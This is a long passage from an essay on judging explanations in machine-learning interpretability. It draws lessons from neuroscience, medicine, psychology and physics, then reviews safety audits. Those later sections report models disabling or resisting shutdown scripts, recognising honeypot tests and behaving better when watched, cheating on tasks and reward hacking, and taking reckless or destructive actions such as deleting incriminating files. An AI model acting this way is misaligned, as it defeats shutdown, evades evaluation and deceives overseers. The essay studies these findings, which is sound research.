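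Usefulness is a less certain guide than Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest, as the two histories above show. The covariate shift story led Ioffe and Szegedy to one of the most successful methods in the field, but it was probably wrong about why the method works. Conversely, someone choosing topics by their practical relevance in 2021 might have passed over full-batch gradient descent, which almost nobody uses, yet studying it led to a much better account of what the learning rate does. Jeffares and van der Schaar could welcome that example, because they value odd cases that improve a general theory. Still, usefulness can help researchers choose what to study, but it cannot replace checking whether an explanation is true. Whether usefulness is a better test for claims about trained networks is a separate question.

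In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) thinks that the field rewards high benchmark scores and theorems about idealized networks, and neglects the ideas that connect the two. He defines an idea as a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, along with where the claim should apply. An idea should predict a *signature*, a pattern that people could look for in a realistic network, and the experiment should be designed to find it.

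One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples starts from the mathematical result that extremely wide networks behave during training like a much simpler model that is linear in its weights. If this carries over to real networks, the simple model should match them early in training, and the match should improve with width and weaken as the network learns its own features. In 2019 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of model and compared them. Such experiments don't require record-breaking models, and Diaz-Rodriguez hopes this would give researchers without large budgets a fairer chance to contribute.

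The history of batch normalization supports his view. The idea of covariate shift circulated for three years before anyone derived a prediction from it that was clear enough to be proved wrong, and then an ordinary image classifier was enough to test it. His standard for success is looser than the one the edge of stability met. He asks that the predicted shape be visible on the whole, with a limited number of exceptions. Real networks are noisy, so this is reasonable if researchers say beforehand how many exceptions they would accept. Otherwise, supporters of an explanation can excuse any failed prediction, as with the misfires of neuron 379.

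## The same problem in other sciences: neuroscience, medicine, psychology and physics

Researchers in older sciences have also dealt with explanations that looked right and whose supporters could excuse any failed prediction. Neuroscience is the closest comparison because people who study neural networks took many of their methods from it, including ablation.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

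Neuroscientists can seldom check whether these methods give the right answer, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches), so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything in it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

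They ablated transistors by forcing one at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped every game for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one game for 186. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and none of them is specifically for Donkey Kong, but someone who did not know how the chip worked might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

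This result is a problem for the strong hypothesis of Leavitt and Morcos, under which selective damage is good evidence of what a unit does. The damage here was perfectly selective, but the obvious interpretation was still wrong. With only three games tested, a transistor can look specific to one because only that game needs a certain operation at the start. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. Similarly, if ablating neuron 379 reduced accuracy only on pictures of wheels and clocks, researchers would need to test many more kinds of picture and ask whether losing some simpler operation could produce the same result.

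Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as a neuroscientist might for a cell in the visual system. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. They show five of these, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness.

Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, a number chosen by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the six closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how the chip works. But someone who had only the six signals would not learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what engineering students learn about it. Similarly, a probe or an SAE can find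 a quantity that a network tracks without revealing the network's algorithm.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from experiments that made the chip do one operation at a time, or from a theory that led them to look for adders. According to Vilas and colleagues, neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but came to understand what each part did only after others had worked out the steps needed to process speech.

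A processor is a poor model of a brain or a neural network in one respect because a small team designed it in tidy modules. Jonas and Kording also tested only a naive use of each method, on a chip that was loading games before play began. Their experiment was possible because they knew what a satisfying answer would look like. Researchers also know this for transformers compiled from a known program, but not for large language models.

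### The dead salmon

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of brain activity, in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods, using a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

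At that threshold, a voxel with no real response passes about once in a thousand tests, so 8,064 voxels should give about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also tend to pass together, partly because the software blurs the image, and the false positives then look like small active regions. When Bennett's team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 5 to 25 per cent.

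The standard software already included these corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the brain-imaging papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had applied one, as had between 60 and 75 per cent of those in four other journals. Correction has since become normal, though not universal. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, looked at 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited a well-known defence of uncorrected thresholds. Of these, 152 used it to justify their own threshold, but only about a fifth of those strictly followed its recommendations.

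The salmon study therefore taught a narrow lesson about counting tests. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Go Figure* that people have "consistently misreferenced" it as proof that functional MRI is unreliable, mostly outside the field but often inside it too. They blame the study's only figure, which shows the salmon's brain before the correction but not after. Bennett's team had lost the original data, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon while showing it a flashing checkerboard. They too found clusters before the correction and none after it.

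The same corrections apply to a search through thousands of SAE items. But they would not have removed the probe's success on a BERT with random weights, because that success, unlike the salmon's active voxels, was not noise.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular part of the brain. The organisers told the teams only to analyse the data as they usually would, and no two teams analysed it in the same way.

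For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams answered yes. For three others only 6 per cent did, and for the remaining five between 21 and 37 per cent did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the most that could disagree is half.

Before the results came out, researchers bet money on what share of teams would report support for each hypothesis. Those who had analysed the data themselves expected 60 per cent on average, and outsiders expected 69 per cent. The actual average was less than a third. The analysts were closer, but they tended to bet in line with their own team's results.

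The teams agreed much better on the maps they made before deciding which voxels were active. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps, yet teams within that group still gave different answers. Taylor and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from thresholding the maps. In their view, the maps mostly show the same pattern at different strengths, and a threshold can turn a small difference in strength into opposite answers.

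The organisers had applied one threshold to everybody's maps, and this left about as much disagreement as before. That is consistent with Taylor's account, since a uniform cut-off still separates a map just above it from one just below it. Taylor and colleagues also show that the results of such a cut-off are unstable. When they removed one person from a group of 47, the number of active clusters fell by a quarter in one case and rose by 18 per cent in another.

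Thresholds explained only part of the disagreement. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to the other teams' maps, and four of those seven teams had used a statistical model that failed to separate the response to possible winnings from the general response to the task.

A circuit is usually a thresholded map as well. Many search methods score each connection's importance and keep the connections above a cut-off. Two analysts with nearly the same scores can therefore publish circuits that look quite different, and Mahale's thousands of analyses of GPT-2 varied greatly in the number of connections they kept. If researchers published the scores along with the circuit, readers could see whether two analysts disagree about the network or only about where to set the cut-off. Brain researchers might settle such a disagreement by combining the teams' maps, which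 did produce a significant consensus for all but one of the hypotheses. Researchers who study neural networks can do better by testing the rival circuits on new inputs.

### Inferring a thought from an active region

Neuroscientists also argue about inferences from activity to mental processes. A researcher who sees activity in Broca's area, a region involved in speech, may conclude that the person was using language. Russell Poldrack (2006) called this reverse inference, and used a database of published brain scans to check how strong it was. Broca's area was active in about 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and in about 8 per cent of the others. A researcher who thought language as likely as not before seeing the scan should then believe in it with a probability of

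0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 0.7

The activity is evidence, but far from proof, because the region is also active in many other tasks. The same calculation applies when somebody finds that an SAE feature labelled "deception" was active and concludes that the model was deceiving. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the feature is active when the model is not deceiving, which the label doesn't indicate. Researchers can measure that rate by running the network on as many honest conversations as they like, without a database of other people's studies.

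### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that these drugs would prevent sudden deaths, and many prescribed them on that basis. But *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989), the preliminary report of a trial of two such drugs, points out that nobody yet knew whether this reasoning was right.

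The trial compared three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. The researchers first gave the patients a drug, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to keep taking the drug or to take the placebo. So, judging by their heartbeats, the treatment had already worked in every patient in the main trial.

Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for encainide and flecainide, two drugs meant to prevent arrhythmia. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The researchers stopped using the two drugs and continued with moricizine in a second trial, designed to include patients at greater risk (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*,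 1992). They stopped that trial early too, because 17 of 665 patients had died or suffered a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, against 3 of 660 who did not take it.

The explanation could have failed in two ways. Extra beats might be a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not have changed the number of deaths. The drugs must also have had some other effect, because more patients died with them than without them, and they probably caused dangerous arrhythmias of their own.

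Records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs showed no sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). An individual doctor could easily have missed it too. The trial's figures imply that among 20 such patients, about 0.7 would die within ten months without the drugs and about 1.7 with them. A doctor who lost two patients would have attributed the deaths to their weak hearts, and would have seen the extra beats disappear in nearly everyone.

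A developer could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a certain direction in its activations is strong whenever the model gives dishonest answers. The developer suppresses the direction, confirms that it is now weak, and announces that the model is more honest. But like the disappearance of the extra beats, the weaker direction doesn't show that the outcome improved. To find out, the developer would have to count dishonest answers before and after the change, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing some other direction of the same size.

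Developers can make this comparison on a single model, whereas the trial needed some 1,500 patients. But the doctors could count deaths, an outcome nobody could dispute. Dishonesty is much harder to count, so a developer may be tempted to go back to measuring the direction.

### Replication and pre-registration in psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. According to *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a positive result, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were also about half as large on average. The Many Labs projects, in which many teams repeated the same studies on different groups of people, found significant effects in about 60 per cent of 51 cases.

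Critics thought the first figure was too pessimistic. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) objected that some of the repeats differed considerably from the originals. One original experiment asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. This is Duhem's problem again, since a failed repeat may count against the original finding or against the assumption that the two experiments were alike. Researchers can avoid this dispute when a network is public, because anyone can run the original experiment on the same weights.

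Psychologists had already found one likely cause of unreliable results, which was the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Even an honest analysis involves more tests than people realise. Suppose an experiment varies three things at once. The usual analysis tests the effect of each one, of each pair in combination, and of all three together, which makes seven tests. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one is about

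1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the same figure for an experiment of this kind.

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) showed how much more often researchers get false positives when they can make choices they do not report. They simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the result was not yet significant, choose whether to account for participants' sex, and drop one of the conditions. Each choice alone raised the false positive rate from 5 per cent to between about 8 and 13 per cent, and all four together raised it to 61 per cent.

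They then used such choices on real students and found, with statistical significance, that people who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than people who had listened to another tune. Readers could tell that the method was at fault because a song cannot change anyone's date of birth, but a false claim about what a neuron detects is seldom so obviously impossible.

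Many psychologists now publicly register their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data, and some journals decide whether to publish on the basis of the plan alone. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared psychology articles accepted this way with ordinary ones. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the articles accepted in advance and in 96 per cent of the ordinary ones. Many of the studies accepted in advance repeated earlier work that somebody doubted, which may explain part of the difference.

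Medicine went through a similar change. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by one American institute. Before 2000, researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, and 17 of the 30 trials published found a benefit. Of the 25 published later, 2 did. Other things changed too, including the care that patients in the comparison group received, so the whole drop cannot be credited to registration.

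Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that pre-registration would not have made their 70 teams choose the same analysis, although it would have made the effects of their choices easier to assess. It also does not make a small sample reliable. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams carried out the same registered experiment on hearing, and their results varied so much that two teams working alone could have reached opposite conclusions.

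Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2 shows that researchers can pre-register work on neural networks. But anyone can run an experiment on a public network in a few minutes and then register a plan that predicts the outcome, whereas a psychologist who registers a plan before testing people cannot have seen the results. A registered prediction about a network is therefore most convincing when the network does not exist yet. For instance, a researcher could commit to a claim about curve neurons, and somebody else could then train a new network from a fresh random initialization and test the claim on it.

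### N-rays and spectral lines

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot, a respected experimenter at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by watching a small spark or a faintly glowing screen in a dark room, which seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. Over the next few years, roughly a hundred scientists and doctors published some 300 papers on N-rays, and several reported that nerves and muscles gave off the rays. Others, including well-known physicists in Britain and Germany, saw nothing. Blondlot thought seeing the effect took practice, and advised observers not to look straight at the screen.

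The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and reported on it in *Nature*. Blondlot's most impressive experiment used an aluminium prism, which was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, as glass spreads light. An observer moved a thin glowing strip across the spectrum and read off the places where it brightened, to within a tenth of a millimetre. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer still reported the bright places in the same positions.

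In another experiment, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to give off rays that made a dim clock face easier to see. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the observer noticed no difference. He also asked the observers to say when his hand was blocking the rays, and they could not. The French magazine *Revue scientifique* later suggested that Blondlot try to tell a box containing a source of N-rays from an identical box without one. He declined, saying that everybody should form their own opinion.

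Blondlot was honest and experienced, and his readings were precise and consistent. Olah and Jermyn argue that a pattern can be too detailed to be an accident. Blondlot's pattern was not an accident, but its detail came from the observers' expectations, since they knew where the bright places ought to be. Wood's tests worked because he changed the apparatus without telling the observers. Cammarata took the same precaution when he sorted photographs without seeing how strongly each one had excited neuron 379.

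Physicists also first found the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight by looking. In 1814 Joseph von Fraunhofer, a German lens maker, saw hundreds of them, and he mapped more than 500 without knowing what they were. He found the same lines in light from the Moon and Venus, which reflect sunlight, and different ones in light from bright stars such as Sirius. He also saw them when he replaced the glass prism with a grating, a set of fine parallel wires or scratches that spreads out light. The lines therefore could not come from the glass, and they remained when the instrument changed, as expected of real lines in the light. Blondlot, by contrast, still reported his spectrum after the prism was removed, when it should have vanished.

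The explanation took almost a century. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own set of lines, and used this to discover two new elements. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths, in nanometres, of four lines of hydrogen:

wavelength = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4)

With m = 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, all very close to the measured values. Balmer had no theory behind it, and a formula adjusted to fit four numbers is weak evidence. But the formula also gives 397.0 for m = 7, where Balmer knew of no line. A colleague then told him that others had already measured that line and several more. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the atom in which electrons jump between fixed energy levels.

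Like Hooke's cells, Fraunhofer's lines were a sound discovery long before anybody could explain them, which supports Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative research. But Fraunhofer said only where the lines were and did not interpret them. Anyone with a good prism could check his claim without special training, and the lines stayed or moved as they should when he changed the light source. The pattern in the weights between curve detectors is a similar kind of observation, but claims about what the pattern is for go further than Fraunhofer did.

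### Where the comparison ends

People who study neural networks have advantages over all of these scientists. They can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. They can also build null models easily, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses. Vilas and colleagues name ease of access as the main difference between interpretability and neuroscience.

These advantages have limits. Researchers can have a complete record of a system and still not understand it. Jonas and Kording had about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each simulated second of a chip, but the methods they tried would not have let them understand it. Exact repetition also proves less than it seems. Getting the same result from the same code, network and sentences shows only that the code works. Psychologists repeat a study with new people, so a success shows that the finding was not peculiar to the first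 group. The equivalent for a neural network is to use a new set of inputs, or to train the network again from a different random start.

Networks also go out of date. A correct explanation from 1990 of how a fly detects motion would still apply to flies today, and the dark lines that Fraunhofer mapped in the sun's spectrum are still at the same wavelengths. Researchers have studied the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small more closely than almost any other, but OpenAI released that model in 2019, developers have since replaced it many times over, and its successors may not do the task in the same way. Because the networks change every year, researchers have less time for the slow repetition of experiments that exposed the problems in psychology. They also have more reason to look for claims that hold across many networks, as the edge of stability does.

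The people who study networks often build them too, so they can test a claim by changing the network, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they trained networks to be less selective. A neuroscientist cannot grow the same brain twenty times with one property changed. But many network researchers work for the companies that sell the models, and they have reasons to hope that an explanation is right, as Blondlot did. Wood could settle whether Blondlot was right because Blondlot let him into the laboratory, where he could handle the prism. An outsider who doubts a claim about the inside of a commercial model can check it directly only if the company gives access to the model's weights.

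## Evidence from use: whether an explanation helps predict, repair or audit a model

Developers who have a model's weights can also use an explanation to predict where the model will fail, to repair a fault, or to look for hidden misbehaviour before release. Success at these tasks supports the explanation only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the explanation were false. Batch normalization, for example, works even though the covariate shift explanation for it was probably wrong. Similarly, a driver who thinks that a stalled engine is tired, and lets it rest for ten minutes, will often get it started again because the excess petrol has evaporated.

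### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main goal. They now start from a practical goal, which they call a North Star, such as being able to tell whether a future AI system is secretly working against its developers. Nobody can test this directly because the system does not exist yet, so they choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They choose only tasks where success would make them more confident that they had come closer to the goal.

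They came to this view partly through their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but although a perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do.

The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should depend on the concept rather than on accidents of the training data, so it should work better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of data. It mostly did not. SAEs also performed poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget chosen knowledge. The team then moved effort away from SAEs.

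The prediction could have failed because of the particular SAEs used, so the failure doesn't refute the idea that networks represent sparse features. But it is better evidence than the reconstruction scores because it bears on a question asked in advance.

Nanda and colleagues still value SAEs for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as internal signals for whether a language model knows about a particular person or place. Changing one such signal altered whether the model said that it didn't know. The team took this effect seriously because they had found the signal without using refusals to answer in the search. Anyone who searches for a direction that makes a model say "I don't know" will probably find one, so the effect alone would be weak evidence.

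Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie, yet miss a model that deceives strategically. They also let researchers choose the proxy task after making a discovery. This makes the test more lenient, because a researcher who tries enough tasks will probably find one on which the discovery seems to help.

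Some researchers advise trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers added to the instructions that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not look inside the network.

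The new instruction worked, but it might also have overridden a weak tendency towards self-preservation, so the result does not fully distinguish between the two explanations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful

Many people who use SAEs to control language models assume that items with clear descriptions will also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs that they trained on three language models. They measured interpretability by the auto-interpretability score. To measure usefulness, they steered with 100 items from each SAE:

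new activations = old activations + (α × m) × v

Here v is the item's direction, m is a scale such as the item's highest activation, and α is the strength, which they chose using one set of instructions and tested on another. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

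Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs two at a time, which gave 4,005 pairs, and asked whether the more interpretable SAE of each pair also steered better. They used Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means the two rankings agreed on roughly 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was about 77 per cent among SAEs with around 50 features active at a time, but there was no clear relation between the rankings among SAEs with several hundred active.

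A description can be right about what activates an item without helping to predict what happens when someone adds the item's direction to the activations, so a weak link between these two kinds of accuracy makes sense.

The researchers also improved steering by choosing the SAE features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. Average scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that runs to 2. They found no relation between an SAE's interpretability and how much it gained from this selection (τ = −0.07), and concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features.

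That conclusion goes too far. The gain is a percentage of each SAE's own starting score, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, which left them less room for a large percentage gain. These SAEs could have gained less and still steered better than the others after the selection.

An explanation can also be true but not useful yet. Researchers have a well-supported account of how a small network adds numbers using waves, but nobody needs that network to do arithmetic. If usefulness were the standard, this account would rank below a crude steering method that nobody understands.

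### The model that recognised its tests

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the new model misbehaved in none of 100 such situations, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But the new model remarked in more than 80 per cent of its answers that the situation looked like a test. It might have become better behaved, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

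To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE items with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two contrasting sentences, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

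Steering with each direction made the model remark on tests less often. The most effective one raised misbehaviour to 8 or 9 per cent. Nanda and colleagues report a rise from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, but that was the maximum, and most directions produced between 0 and 5 per cent. The researchers also steered against ten random SAE items with the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it less likely that any sufficiently strong steering would have had the same effect. The comparison is weaker for the four sentence-based directions, because their strengths varied.

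In other situations the effect was small or absent. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the new model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that much of the improvement was genuine.

However, steering may have worked for the wrong reason. A direction could combine awareness of tests with something like ethical caution, and removing the caution would increase misbehaviour even if the awareness had no effect. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the contrasting sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour, but it could not rule it out. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, so steering might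 have damaged its ability to reason about the situation.

The researchers therefore also studied the model without steering it. They took 1,000 answers from an earlier version and checked whether four of the SAE features were more active when the model behaved well. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the explanation, because steering had not pushed the model into an unusual state, but the features account for only a little of the variation in behaviour.

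Anthropic repeated the work on Claude Opus 4.5 and reported less clear results in that model's *System Card* (2025). The developers suspected that training on situations like the honeypots had taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, so they tried to repair this by removing such situations from Opus 4.5's training. An early version remarked on tests less often, but by the end of training the rate was similar to Sonnet 4.5's.

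In automated audits, steering Opus 4.5 away from awareness of being tested modestly increased misbehaviour. Steering along random directions also increased it, though less, so part of the effect came from steering itself. In tests of deception and flattery, random directions sometimes changed the scores about as much as the chosen ones. Anthropic inferred that awareness of being tested influenced Opus 4.5 less than it influenced Sonnet 4.5. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the chosen directions captured this awareness less well in Opus 4.5.

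### The case for understanding everything

In the same month as the DeepMind team's announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal the team had given up, a full understanding of how networks work. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was speaking personally, compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again. The repair may hold for a while, but nobody knows what will break it. Future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it will stop working.

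Gao also argues that this research does have clear tests. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones predicted from their written explanations, and check whether the network still performs as well. This is a severe test, because a vague or wrong explanation would produce the wrong activations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time.

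As an example of progress, Gao says that the 2022 circuit for the indirect-object task contained more than two dozen attention heads, whereas his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six much smaller parts. But the team found these smaller circuits in new models it had trained to be easier to interpret. The smaller circuits are therefore good evidence that a network can work in a simple way, but weaker evidence that ordinary networks do.

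One commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable. Answering even one question about a network with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and backup components make this hard in practice. Another commenter, who supports Gao, argues that if developers find an internal signal of bad behaviour and train the model to suppress it, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. Developers who understand the cause of the behaviour have a better chance of removing it.

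A critic of the DeepMind team argued that practical goals steer people away from great discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some researchers to follow their curiosity. But they think too many already do, and suggest pausing to check for progress after about two weeks.

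The examples of Newton and Darwin are a good reason not to demand useful results early, but they don't justify doing without predictions. Nobody could have foreseen most uses of Newton's theory, but astronomers could test it by predicting the return of a comet. Nanda and colleagues accept a correct prediction about a model as a proxy task, provided that understanding the behaviour matters for their larger goal, so the two programmes differ less on this point than their names suggest.

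### The practical record

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, August 2025) reviews what interpretability has achieved and replies to several kinds of sceptic. Some think that networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that networks should be easier to study than living things, because people build them and can run them exactly, and that biologists have not given up. Others think that engineers need results more than theories. Potts answers that structural engineers would not want to do without models of wind.

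Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved any models, pointing out that in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of visualizing networks to find a better image classifier. Studies of how language models keep track of word order also helped developers build models that can handle much longer texts. However, Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability. Under this broad definition, nearly any careful debugging is a success for the field, so such successes give little support to particular claims about features and circuits.

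Potts conceded that interpretability had no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its answers. Developers found the causes by informal analysis and corrected them through training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used circuits or activations to do this. Potts would rely on extensive behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

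The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, came closer to a success for interpretability. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made the tests less trustworthy. Its answers already showed this, but interpretability added evidence that the recognition affected its behaviour, including when it didn't mention a test.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, and used the pair in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in more than 5 per cent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, although in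 most of them it almost never said so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description could help with this even if some of its details are false. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. Some succeeded even without access to the model's training data. This matters because Nanda and colleagues had objected to an earlier auditing game in which teams could search the training data, and they thought some of the winning approaches amounted to an elaborate text search.

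Anthropic's later reports make broad claims based on such methods. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and was aware at the time that they were transgressive. In November it reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

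To produce these percentages, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the evidence connects the model's evaluation awareness to something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge can find a connection convincing even if nobody has tested it by changing the awareness to see what happens. Anthropic did run that kind of test with Sonnet 4.5.

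A simple behavioural experiment can answer part of the question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable models often cheat and added one line to the instructions, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment needs no access to the model's internals, and any interpretability method that claims to measure the influence of tests should be able to improve on it. It cannot show what happens when a model already suspects a test, because the added line would then give the model no new information.

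Astral Codex Ten's overview *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) says that attempts to use SAE-style maps of features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler tools. That month the interpretability company Goodfire announced probes, which are among the simplest tools in the field, that detect reward hacking as it happens. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating. A probe can be useful for monitoring if it is accurate on new cases, but that accuracy would not establish the claim in the announcement's title, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), because a signal that accompanies cheating need not be knowledge of it.

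### Predicting a failure nobody has seen

Lee and colleagues, who set three standards for interpretability claims that are to help evaluate models, graded four common families of methods by them:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks built to reason through concepts that people chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of which words a model attends to | No | No | No |
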